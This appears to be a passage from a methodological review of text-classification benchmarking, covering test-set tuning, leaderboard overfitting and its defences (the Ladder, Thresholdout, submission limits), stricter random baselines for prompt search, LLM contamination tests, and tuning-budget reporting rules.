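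Tuning on the test set can favour either the new method or the baselines. In the gzip paper it favoured the baselines, because Jiang and colleagues had tuned only the neural networks on test data. In a 2026 audit that Fregonara and colleagues cite, Koleiev and others deliberately tuned one drug-property prediction model on test data, and it rose into the top ranks of public leaderboards.

Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers who must compare a new method with results tuned on the test set should tune the new method on the test set too, and say so. Their experiment supports this when every method gets a similar number of tries. The advice is harder to apply to published text classification scores, because researchers often don't report which data they used for tuning or how many versions they tried.

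## Leaderboards that limit what each submission learns

An organiser who keeps the test labels on a server can control how much each submission reveals about them. Each published score reveals a little about the labels, and a researcher who submits often can accumulate this information. The resulting score inflation has usually been mild in ordinary research, but it can be very large in the worst case. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how far analysts can trust results from a dataset when earlier results on the same data shaped their later questions.

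### A high score from random labels

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a two-class leaderboard that needs no classifier and never looks at the texts.

1. Submit k lists of random labels, choosing each label by a coin toss.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. For each text, take the label that most of the kept lists chose, and submit the result.

Each random list scores slightly above or below 50% by chance. If a list scored 51%, each of its votes is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. One such vote is barely better than a guess, but combining hundreds of them gives more accurate labels.

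Suppose the 3,554 test labels of MR were on a server. A random list's score has a standard error of 0.84 points, and the lists above 50% exceed it by 0.67 points on average. After 1,000 submissions, the attacker keeps about 500 lists. On any one text, the expected number of right votes is 253.3 out of 500, with a standard deviation of 11.2, so the majority is right about 61.8% of the time. For n test texts the expected score is roughly

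Φ(√(k/(πn))),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Submissions | Expected score of the best single list | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 | 53.2 | 82.8 |

The attacker has learned nothing about film reviews, and the final list contains no rule for labelling a new sentence. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final list scored far from 50% on the leaderboard but did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

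Rounding the published scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.7 points on MR. Kaggle's scores at the time were much more precise, rounded to five decimal places.

### Why one adaptive step is enough

If a researcher fixes all k submissions before seeing any score, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% gives

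ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)).

On MR the error is then at most 3.9 points for 1,000 submissions and only 4.3 points for 10,000.

This bound does not cover the attacker's final list, because that list depends on the earlier scores. Each of the k random lists may score above or below 50%, so there are 2^k possible sets of kept lists and up to 2^k possible final lists. As with k-bit descriptions of models, an error bound that covers all of them grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n). The attack achieves this rate even though only its last submission is adaptive.

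*The Generic Holdout* states the same contrast in terms of how many questions n examples can support. The number is exponential in n if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but only proportional to n if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the raw answers to earlier ones. More sophisticated ways of answering raise the second number to about n². Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can answer many more questions than that and get them all accurate.

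### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces one of these methods, an algorithm called Thresholdout. It controls access to a holdout, which is a set of examples that the analyst does not train on, such as a test set.

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
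2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, which makes the procedure differentially private. Researchers first developed differential privacy to protect personal data. It means that replacing any single example hardly changes the probability of any answer, so the answers cannot depend much on the quirks of particular examples.

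Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst picked 500 variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

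The method would need changes to work for modern text classifiers. A fine-tuned language model often labels nearly all of its training texts correctly. Its training accuracy would therefore usually exceed its holdout accuracy by more than the threshold, and almost every submission would use up some of the budget. The organiser could compare the holdout accuracy with a validation score instead, since the proof does not require the first estimate to come from the training set.

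The proof also requires far more data than text benchmarks have. With its constants, answering 100 questions to within 4 points at 95% confidence takes about 8.6 million holdout texts, even with a budget of one. The simulation used looser settings that the proof does not cover.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoided the limit on adaptive questions by requiring a leaderboard to keep an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has a single setting, a margin η.

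1. When a submission arrives, compute its accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. If this is higher than the last published score by more than η, publish the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

If the margin is 1 point and the published score is 80%, a submission with 80.7% accuracy gets the answer 80%, and one with 81.4% gets 81%. The score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. A list of the rounds in which it rose, with the new values, therefore contains everything the researcher has learned about the labels. Few such lists are possible, so the bound for fixed submissions still holds with a modest increase.

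Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the published score is within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best submission. They also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k/n).

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small test sets. With the best choice of margin, the bound after 1,000 submissions is about 23 points on MR and about 12 on IMDB. But the bound hardly grows after that. A million submissions would raise it to only about 27 points on MR, while the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard would by then have reached 100%.

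In practice the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven set a new record, so an attacker learns of only about seven useful lists instead of 500. A vote among those seven would score roughly 53% on MR. When Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder in this way, the final score was no further from 50% than the expected best of k random lists.

### The version without a margin to choose

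A good margin is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the current best, text by text, and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. The new submission must lead by more than one standard error, s/√n. For two MR classifiers that agree on 85% of the texts, the required lead is 0.65 points, or about 23 sentences. The leaderboard rounds the published score to the nearest 1/n.

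The test is lenient, corresponding to a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call it mainly heuristic because submissions may depend on the test set and the test does not correct for the many comparisons.

They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition to predict photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples, and the private one used the rest. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

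The competition had shown little overfitting even without the Ladder, so the experiment is good evidence that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it stops overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

The Ladder usually keeps a best score for each team, which assumes that no team has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a safer variant that keeps one best score for each rank on the leaderboard.

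Limiting the number of submissions makes the guarantee much more useful. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI agents yes-or-no feedback, a one-bit version of the Ladder. With at most 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, their bound on the error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With MR's 3,554 texts, the bound for the seventh improvement would be 5.6 points.

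### Hidden labels and submission limits

Most organisers use cruder protections. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical arrangement, in which researchers upload predictions for unlabelled test texts to a website that scores them, as on Kaggle. Each user may submit twice a day. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a harder successor, also limits submissions to six a month.

*SuperGLUE* also forbids researchers from using the unlabelled test texts to develop a system, or from sharing information between test examples. TextGCN, which puts the test texts into its training graph, would break both rules.

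Two submissions a day add up to 730 a year. On GLUE's film-review task, which has about 1,800 test sentences, a year of the majority-vote attack would score about 64%. The attack would be pointless there, because Wang and colleagues' best baseline scored 91.6% honestly. But on GLUE's pronoun task, WNLI, which has only 146 test examples, it would score about 90%, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common label.

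An attacker could learn every WNLI test label in 147 submissions by changing one answer at a time. This works because the GLUE website shows a separate score for each task, and one WNLI answer is worth 0.7 points. The attack would take 74 days under GLUE's limit and about two years at six submissions a month. How well a submission limit protects a benchmark's labels therefore depends on the size of its smallest test set.

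Only four of GLUE's nine tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) have test labels that had never been public. The other five reuse datasets whose labels were already public, so hiding them gives less protection.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that organisers rank contestants only on examples for which the system never reported a score, which is the principle behind Kaggle's private test sets.

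Submission limits also do not affect papers that report GLUE validation scores rather than test scores, such as *EmbBERT* (2025), a study of a small language model for devices with little memory.

### Many tasks, many ways to be best

The Ladder works because few submissions set a record. Blum and Hardt point out that this explanation may also apply to ordinary leaderboards. If researchers act only on results that clearly beat the previous best, they behave as if they were using the Ladder.

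In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, examined what happens when a benchmark has several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, and its users weight them differently. Suppose three models have the following accuracies on two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
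| C | 10 | 90 | 50 |

If the models are submitted in this order and the leaderboard shows only the average score, C sets no record and its developer learns almost nothing. But C is the best model for someone who cares only about task 2. With more tasks, many more submissions can be best under some weighting of the tasks, and each gives its developer new information.

Allouah and Duchi prove that this causes a phase transition in the number of test examples needed to keep the best scores accurate over k adaptive submissions:

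- For any fixed number of criteria, the number of examples needed grows as log k, as it would without adaptive choices.
- Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, it grows as √k. This is as hard as giving accurate answers to k arbitrary adaptive questions.

Between these two regimes, the test data needed for adaptive choices grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The √k rate applies to the best possible method, which adds carefully chosen noise. A leaderboard that publishes raw scores needs a test set whose size is proportional to k, as the majority-vote attack shows.

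The logarithm of a million is about 14, so the number of criteria does not have to be large. However, the theorem does not specify the constant, so it is unclear whether GLUE's nine tasks count as few or many. The result holds even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately best.

The risk comes mainly from letting users weight the tasks however they like. If users can rank models only by one task at a time, the √k regime begins when the number of tasks is of order k instead of log k. Publishing every model's score on every task removes this protection, because readers can then compute any weighted average themselves.

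### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks of large language models, using stored answers. They chose two good models with different strengths and built thousands of "prompt routers", each of which picks one of the two models at random for each question. The final router sends each question to the model that most of the kept routers had chosen. This is the majority-vote attack, except that the random choice is between two models' answers instead of two labels.

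Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a router's average only if it set a new record. With task profiles, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. They measured the gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions, and counted "false winners", final routers that ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The table gives the 90th percentile of the largest gap during a run, in points, and the share of false winners over 250 trials.

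| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | Gap, task profiles | Gap, single score | False winners, task profiles | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
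| Average | | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every first place was false.

The gaps include ordinary sampling error. On HELM Lite, the attacker with a single score almost never received feedback about a router (0.008 routers per trial on average), yet the gap was still 2.0 points. With task profiles, the attacker saw the profiles of about 13,000 routers per trial, and the gap was 2.6 points larger. That increase is a better estimate than the full gap of what the richer feedback added.

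Requiring a clear improvement, as the Ladder does, helped less with task profiles than with a single score. On HELM Capabilities, with a margin of 0.5 points, the false-winner rate was 66.8% with task profiles and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins lowered the rate further but can also hide real improvements.

### Text benchmarks that average many tasks

GLUE and SuperGLUE rank systems by their average score over several tasks, and GLUE's website also shows the score on each task. This is more feedback than Allouah and Duchi gave their attacker, who saw nothing for routers that an earlier submission had beaten on every task. A developer whose average has not improved can still see a record score on one task and build on it. The reassuring evidence from ImageNet and most of the Kaggle competitions concerns a single score, so it may not apply to benchmarks that show several.

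This makes submission limits more important. At two submissions a day, a single user would need almost three years to make the 2,048 submissions in the LiveBench attack and 45 years to make 32,768. At six a month, the shorter attack would take 28 years. Other users' published scores don't help an attacker much, because the attack requires the predictions behind each score. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development, without any intent to cheat.

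If an organiser publishes task scores only for systems that clearly raise the average, readers lose scores they often need. For example, someone choosing a classifier for product reviews cares about the sentiment task, and a system with a mediocre average may be the best at it.

None of these mechanisms can protect the older text datasets, because researchers already have the labels. Papers on graph networks usually report results on five of these datasets, which gives each new method five chances to get the best score on one.

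## Prompted language models: prompt search and test data seen before

Large language models cause two further problems for benchmarks. They are trained on text gathered from across the web, which may include the test set. They also make it very easy for researchers to try many prompts and report only the best result.

A language model can classify a text without any training on the task. The researcher writes a prompt, such as "Is this film review positive or negative?", adds the review, and takes the model's answer as the label. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the text. A few-shot prompt also includes a few labelled examples, called demonstrations.

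A prompted model's score can change a lot with the wording of the instruction, the layout, and the choice and order of the demonstrations. Researchers therefore try many prompts on a validation set and keep the best. This is the same selection problem as choosing among 30 trained versions of a classifier, but a new prompt needs no training, so a search can cover hundreds of prompts. The validation sets are also often small, with 100 or 200 examples.

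### The best of many random guessers

Researchers usually check that a prompted model beats chance, which is 50% accuracy for two classes. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that this is too easy a test when researchers pick the best of many prompts. They compare the best of t prompts with the expected score of the best of t random classifiers, which they call the maximum random baseline.

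Suppose the validation set has n examples and a guesser gets each one right with probability p, which is one divided by the number of classes. Let F(k) be the binomial probability that one guesser gets at most k examples right. The best of t guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. The best guesser therefore gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t, and its expected accuracy is

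(1/n) Σ k [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t],

where k runs from 0 to n and F(−1) = 0. With t = 1, this reduces to p, the ordinary chance level.

If 200 prompts each guess independently at random on 100 validation examples from two balanced classes, one prompt has about a 1 in 300 chance of getting 64 or more right, and so a 0.9967 chance of getting 63 or fewer right. The chance that all 200 get 63 or fewer right is 0.9967^200, or about 0.51, so the best of them gets at least 64 right almost half the time. Summing over all possible scores gives an expected best score of about 64%. A prompt selected by such a search with 62% accuracy would be 12 points above ordinary chance but still below the expected best score from guessing.

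Even with ten prompts, the baseline is 57.7%. A larger validation set lowers it quickly. With 200 prompts, it is 54.3% for 1,000 validation examples and 52.3% for 3,554, the size of MR's test set.

### How many results fail the stricter test

Yauney and Mimno tried 200 sets of demonstrations on each of 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied language tests. They used prompts with one, two or four demonstrations and six models with about seven billion weights each, stored at reduced precision to make the tasks harder. In 255 of the 288 experiments, the best prompt beat ordinary chance. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the maximum random baseline. Five of the 16 tasks accounted for 51 of the 56 failures.

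Published results did better. Yauney and Mimno applied their baseline to the best scores from two earlier studies of prompt wording and layout.

| Results | Prompts tried | Beat ordinary chance | Also beat the best random guesser | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording, BIG-bench Hard | 10 | 152 | 147 | 3.3% |
| Instruction wording, BIG-bench Lite | 10 | 116 | 109 | 6.0% |
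| Prompt layout, Super-NaturalInstructions | 320 | 51 | 46 | 9.8% |

Of 319 results, 17 (5%) failed. Most of the models in these studies did far better than chance, so a stricter chance baseline rarely changed the outcome.

The maximum random baseline is calculated for independent guessers, but 200 prompts for one model often produce the same answers. This makes the baseline too strict, so a prompt that scores below it may still be slightly better than guessing.

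A score above the baseline is not necessarily accurate, either. Suppose 200 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 validation examples, the best prompt would score about 91% if their errors were independent, and about 86% if any two prompts agreed on 90% of the examples. Both scores are far above the baseline, but they are about 11 and 6 points too high.

Readers often cannot compute the baseline because papers leave out the number of prompts. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found six that used several prompts. Three of the six said they reported the best score, and only one of those gave the number of times it had used the validation set.

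### Testing for contamination on AG News and IMDB

Contamination is the presence of benchmark texts or labels in a language model's pretraining data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes contamination with test texts alone from contamination with both texts and labels. Including the labels is more serious, because the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of inferring it from the text. Test texts can enter the pretraining data through copies elsewhere on the web, even if the developer never downloads the dataset.

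A developer can search the training data for strings that also occur in the test set. Outsiders can rarely do this, so they have to infer contamination from a model's answers. Two early tests covered AG News and IMDB.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave a model the names of a dataset and split and the first part of a text, and told it to finish the text exactly as in the dataset. They drew ten texts from each split and counted the split as contaminated if the model produced one exact copy or two near copies. GPT-4 met this threshold on both the training and test sets of AG News, but only on the training set of IMDB. GPT-3.5 met it on neither dataset.

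The same two researchers then tried an easier task in *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023). They showed a model the original text next to three versions in which GPT-4 had replaced some words with synonyms, and asked which one came from the dataset, with "none of these" as a fifth option. Models tend to pick some positions in a list more often than others, so the researchers placed the original only in positions the model otherwise rarely picked. The table shows the share of 100 test texts that each method flagged as seen before, using the upper end of the quiz's estimates.

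| Model | IMDB, completion | IMDB, quiz | AG News, completion | AG News, quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 82% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 55% | 0% | 82% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 14% | 0% | 23% |

The completion test probably misses most contamination. When Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on texts from two new datasets, the completion test flagged 1% of those texts, while the quiz flagged 87% in one dataset and 70% in the other. The quiz flagged at most 5% of the texts they had held back from training.

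Golchin and Surdeanu did not run this control on GPT-4, which had the highest results. GPT-4 had also written the altered versions, so it may have had other ways to pick out the original. On a set of coding problems, the quiz flagged about 56% for GPT-4, more than twice the 25% that OpenAI had found by searching its own training data. They point out that OpenAI's search was approximate.

Neither test measures how much the accuracy rose. Recognising a film review may not improve a model's accuracy, especially if the model would have classified the review correctly anyway.

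### What contamination does to scores

Most later work uses other benchmarks. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two common approaches. One is to reword the test questions and see whether accuracy falls, and the other is to compare accuracy on questions published before and after the model's training data ended. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), most of the six models tested lost accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as the wording moved further from the original. The average loss was largest in law and ethics, at 20 points. Rewording can also make a question harder, so such a drop is only indirect evidence of memorisation.

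Results differ between benchmarks. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports largely no evidence of contamination on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It also notes that there is little firm evidence about which data the commercial models were trained on, which makes any test hard to judge.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, avoided this problem by using pairs of models from an earlier project. Both models in a pair had the same training, except that one model's training data also included test questions from five benchmarks, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. The difference between the two models' scores on these questions is the effect of contamination.

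Wei and colleagues tested four simple detectors, which look for texts that a model predicts unusually well. They measured how often a detector ranked a contaminated question above a clean one, where 50% is chance.

| Copies of the question in training | Detector's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% to 56% |
| 16 | 66% to 79% |
| 64 or 256 | 98% to 100% |

A model may have been trained on the test set even if a detector finds no sign of it. Many copies of AG News and IMDB exist online, so a model may have been trained on their texts more than once, but nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can count the copies in its training data.

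Removing the contaminated questions does not always give the right score. Suppose a model has seen 30% of the questions and answers 95% of those and 70% of the others correctly. Its raw score is 77.5%, and dropping the seen questions gives 70%. But if the seen questions were harder, and the model would have got only half of them right without having seen them, its proper score is 64%. Wei and colleagues therefore also estimate how the model would have answered each contaminated question. For this, they propose that developers add a few test questions to the training data and record which ones. Ten such examples were enough to adjust a simple detector. The method needs the developer's cooperation, and their benchmarks do not include the older text classification datasets, where the effect on scores may differ.

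Contamination can also change a ranking. A support vector machine (SVM) trained only on a dataset's training texts does not benefit from copies of the test set on the web, so contamination raises a language model's score relative to the SVM's.

### Commercial models that change

A published prompt and a public dataset are not enough to reproduce a result if the model has changed. Companies can update or withdraw a model at any time. Golchin and Surdeanu named the exact versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they tested, dated June 13, 2023, but others can repeat those tests only while OpenAI still offers those versions.

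An unchanged model may give different answers to the same request. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, sent each of 6,324 requests twice to Jev, a commercial classification model, and 173 of the labels (2.7%) changed. Almost all of the changes were in low-confidence answers.

This variation alone has little effect on accuracy. On a two-class test set as large as MR's, 2.7% is about 97 labels. Each changed label either corrects an error or introduces one, and if both are equally likely, the score typically moves by about 0.3 points, less than half its sampling error. An update to the model could change the score much more.

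Šuppa and Kopčan recorded all responses and plan to release them. Other researchers can then recompute the scores and look for mistakes like the one in the gzip paper's tie-breaking, but they cannot confirm that Jev would give the same answers again. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep an exact copy.

### Twelve methods on 22 datasets

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, used only downloadable models. They tested three traditional methods, four smaller pretrained models of BERT's generation, and five large language models with seven or eight billion weights, which they fine-tuned instead of prompting. Every method ran on the same splits, with ten-fold cross-validation on 19 datasets and five-fold on the three largest.

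The table gives macro-F1 scores for one method of each kind on some of the datasets, and the average over all 22, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Reuters, 90 topics | 33.2 | 41.9 | 41.5 |
| Ohsumed | 72.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| AG News | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| TREC (types of question) | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
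| Film-review sentences | 77.3 | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| Average of 22 datasets | 74.8 | 82.8 | 86.1 |

A large language model had the highest score on 21 of the 22 datasets. The exception was Reuters, where the smaller model BART led with 42.2 and logistic regression tied with Llama 3.1 at 41.5.

On these averages, Llama 3.1 leads RoBERTa by 3.3 points and the support vector machine by 11.3. The paper's summary gives average leads of 1.9% and about 7% for the large models, and a maximum lead of 4.9% over the smaller ones. These figures do not match the results table, where the best large model beats the best smaller one by 7.5 points on one of the film-review datasets.

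The 22 datasets are also less varied than they might appear. Two of them have exactly 10,662 film-review sentences in two classes, the same as MR, and three more are film-review collections of similar size. Leaving out all five lowers Llama's lead over RoBERTa only slightly, to 3.1 points, and its lead over the support vector machine to 9.3 points.

Cunha and colleagues tuned their baselines unevenly. They tried ten settings for the support vector machine, but kept the learning rate of the smaller pretrained models at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which was too high for BERT on Ohsumed in the comparison by Scherp and colleagues. They did no search for the large models, so both groups of neural models might improve with more tuning. The neural models also received at most the first 256 word pieces of each text, which probably explains why the support vector machine does so well on the long posts of 20 Newsgroups.

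Cunha and colleagues did not test for contamination. Most of Llama 3.1's largest leads over the smaller models were on film reviews and scientific abstracts, which are common online. Contamination or better language ability could produce this pattern, and the study cannot separate the two. The team published its code, data splits and results, so others can check the comparison. Repeating all the experiments would be slow, since they took about 6,400 hours of computing. The large models took on average 590 times as long as the traditional methods and 8.5 times as long as the smaller pretrained ones.

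### Decision models in 24 published papers

Šuppa and Kopčan asked whether researchers still need to train a classifier for each task. They tested Jev, one of a new type of commercial service that takes a text and a question with fixed answer options and returns a probability for each option. They took 24 papers from major language-processing conferences between 2024 and 2026 and replaced each paper's classifier with Jev, keeping the paper's test data, label definitions and measure as far as possible. This gave 46 English test sets.

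With only a prompt, Jev matched the published score on 12 of the 46 test sets, meaning it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower. It did so on all 8 where the published method had not learned from the task's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had. Jev most often failed because the annotators followed a rule that is not clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, they also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. They gave this label to 150 test posts, while Jev gave it to 85.

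Šuppa and Kopčan then gave several methods the same 500 labelled training texts, plus a validation set of 376 to 1,000 texts, on 13 tasks where the prompt had scored below the published method. They measured how much of that gap each method closed. If the prompt scores 60 and the published method 80, a method that scores 74 closes 70% of the gap.

| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Tasks where it matched the published score |
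|---|---|---|
| Jev, prompt adjusted for how common each label is | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev, questions found by automatic search | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model scored significantly higher than the best smaller trained model on nine of the 13 tasks and significantly lower on none. This agrees with the ranking in Cunha and colleagues' study. The trained models might do better than these results show, because Šuppa and Kopčan tuned them only lightly and ran Qwen with one seed.

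The automatic search raises the prompt-selection problem on a larger scale. In each of four rounds, a language model proposes 20 new questions, and the program scores them by cross-validation on the training texts. The program then compares the best sets of questions on the validation set, keeps a candidate only if it gains at least one point, and tests the winner once.

But Šuppa and Kopčan had designed the search itself over several rounds on eight of the 13 tasks, checking test scores as they went. They disclose this, and say they recorded every test score and will release them all. Readers can then count how often the test sets influenced the design, which most papers on prompts do not allow.

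The other five tasks are a partial check, because the researchers ran them only after finalizing the search. The median share of the gap closed was again 72% (range 33% to 106%), so there is no sign of large inflation on the first eight tasks. Five tasks are too few to rule out a smaller effect, and three of them come from papers that also supplied tasks used to design the search.

The choice of baseline made more difference. GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, closed 35% to 40% of the gap on the first eight tasks, about half as much as the new search. When Šuppa and Kopčan gave GEPA labelled examples and the adjustment for label frequency, it closed 66% of the gap, which was not significantly different from the new search's result.

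They accepted the published scores of the 24 papers but corrected some comparisons. One paper had tuned a setting on its test data, so they used its untuned score. Another paper's main result did not match its released predictions, so they compared Jev with a result that did. One of Jev's largest wins, by 11.7 points on checking summaries for factual errors, was against a weaker version of the published method because the material for the best version was not public.

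They did not test any model for contamination, and the training data of Jev and the other models are secret. They warn that the developers of Clef, a similar model, had reported results on two datasets that underlie several of the test sets where Clef did much better than Jev. If Jev had seen some test sets before, its scores would be too high, and some of its 12 matches with published methods could be false. Contamination of Jev probably does not explain the 34 test sets where the published method won, since it would normally have helped Jev. The result for the fine-tuned Qwen model is less certain, because Qwen may have seen the same test data.

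## Reporting rules proposed for comparing classifiers

Šuppa and Kopčan's log of every test score is unusual. Most papers on text classification report one score per method and omit how many versions the researchers tried and how much the score varies between runs. Since 2018, several groups have proposed rules to fill these gaps. Some only require researchers to report facts they already have, while others require dozens of extra training runs.

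### Equal tuning budgets

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for showing readers how much a score depends on the amount of tuning behind it. The method applies to random search, in which the researcher draws every configuration at random, and it reuses the validation scores that the search already produces.

1. Train B configurations and sort their validation scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B.
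2. For each budget n from 1 to B, estimate the expected best score of n tries as Σ vᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ], where i runs from 1 to B.
3. Plot the estimates against n, with one curve for each method.

The bracketed term is the probability that the best of n random draws from the B scores is the i-th score. Suppose five configurations scored 30, 34, 36, 38 and 40. The formula gives 35.6 for one try (the plain average), 37.5 for two and 39.2 for five. If a paper reports only the 40, readers can't tell that someone with time for two tries should expect about 2.5 points less. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already proposed reporting the expected best of n runs.

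Dodge and colleagues illustrated their method on a version of the SST film-review sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive. They tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression on word counts and of a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to about ten configurations, and the network did with more. A researcher who tried five configurations of each could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tried fifty.

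The network finished with a best validation accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression. The gap is eight of the 1,101 validation sentences, or about half a standard error, so the example is stronger evidence that rankings depend on the budget than that the network is the better classifier.

Classifiers given the same number of tries can also use very different amounts of computing time. One run of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, and one of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so all 50 runs of logistic regression took about as long as two of the network. Dodge and colleagues suggest using running time as the budget when running times differ. They did this for ELMo, a pretrained network that supplies word vectors, on the two-label version of SST. With less than two hours, older and simpler word vectors were the best choice. With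 between six hours and a day, it was better to use ELMo unchanged, and with ten days, to fine-tune it.

The curves can also reveal unequal tuning in published work. SciTail is a dataset for deciding whether one sentence about science follows from another, and the paper that introduced it compared a new model with three others. Dodge and colleagues reran all four and used the curves to estimate how many random hyperparameter trials each would need to match its published score. The simple word-overlap baseline needed two, and the new model needed 20. With more tuning, every model did substantially better than its published score. The original paper did not report its search ranges, so Dodge and colleagues chose their own, and the estimates depend on that choice.

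They derive a rule from such cases for comparing methods with different tuning budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more would not overturn the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, its lead may come from the method, the tuning or both. TextGCN's original 13.7-point lead over logistic regression on Ohsumed is an example of the second case, because Yao and colleagues had tuned only their own network.

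The formula requires independent random tries, so it does not cover manual tuning, in which each attempt depends on the last. Researchers also know good search ranges for familiar methods from earlier work, which no curve can include. The scores are still inflated because researchers choose the best one on validation data.

### A dispute over the estimate

The formula draws from the B scores with replacement, so the same configuration can come up twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low on average, and proposed drawing without replacement. In the example with five scores, this raises the expected best of two tries from 37.5 to 38.0.

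Simulations of the original formula used real tuning results for two neural networks on Reuters news stories. With 25 tries per network and budgets of 20 to 25, the formula on average ranked the simpler network higher when the other was truly better. At a budget of 20, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time, even with 50 tries to draw on.

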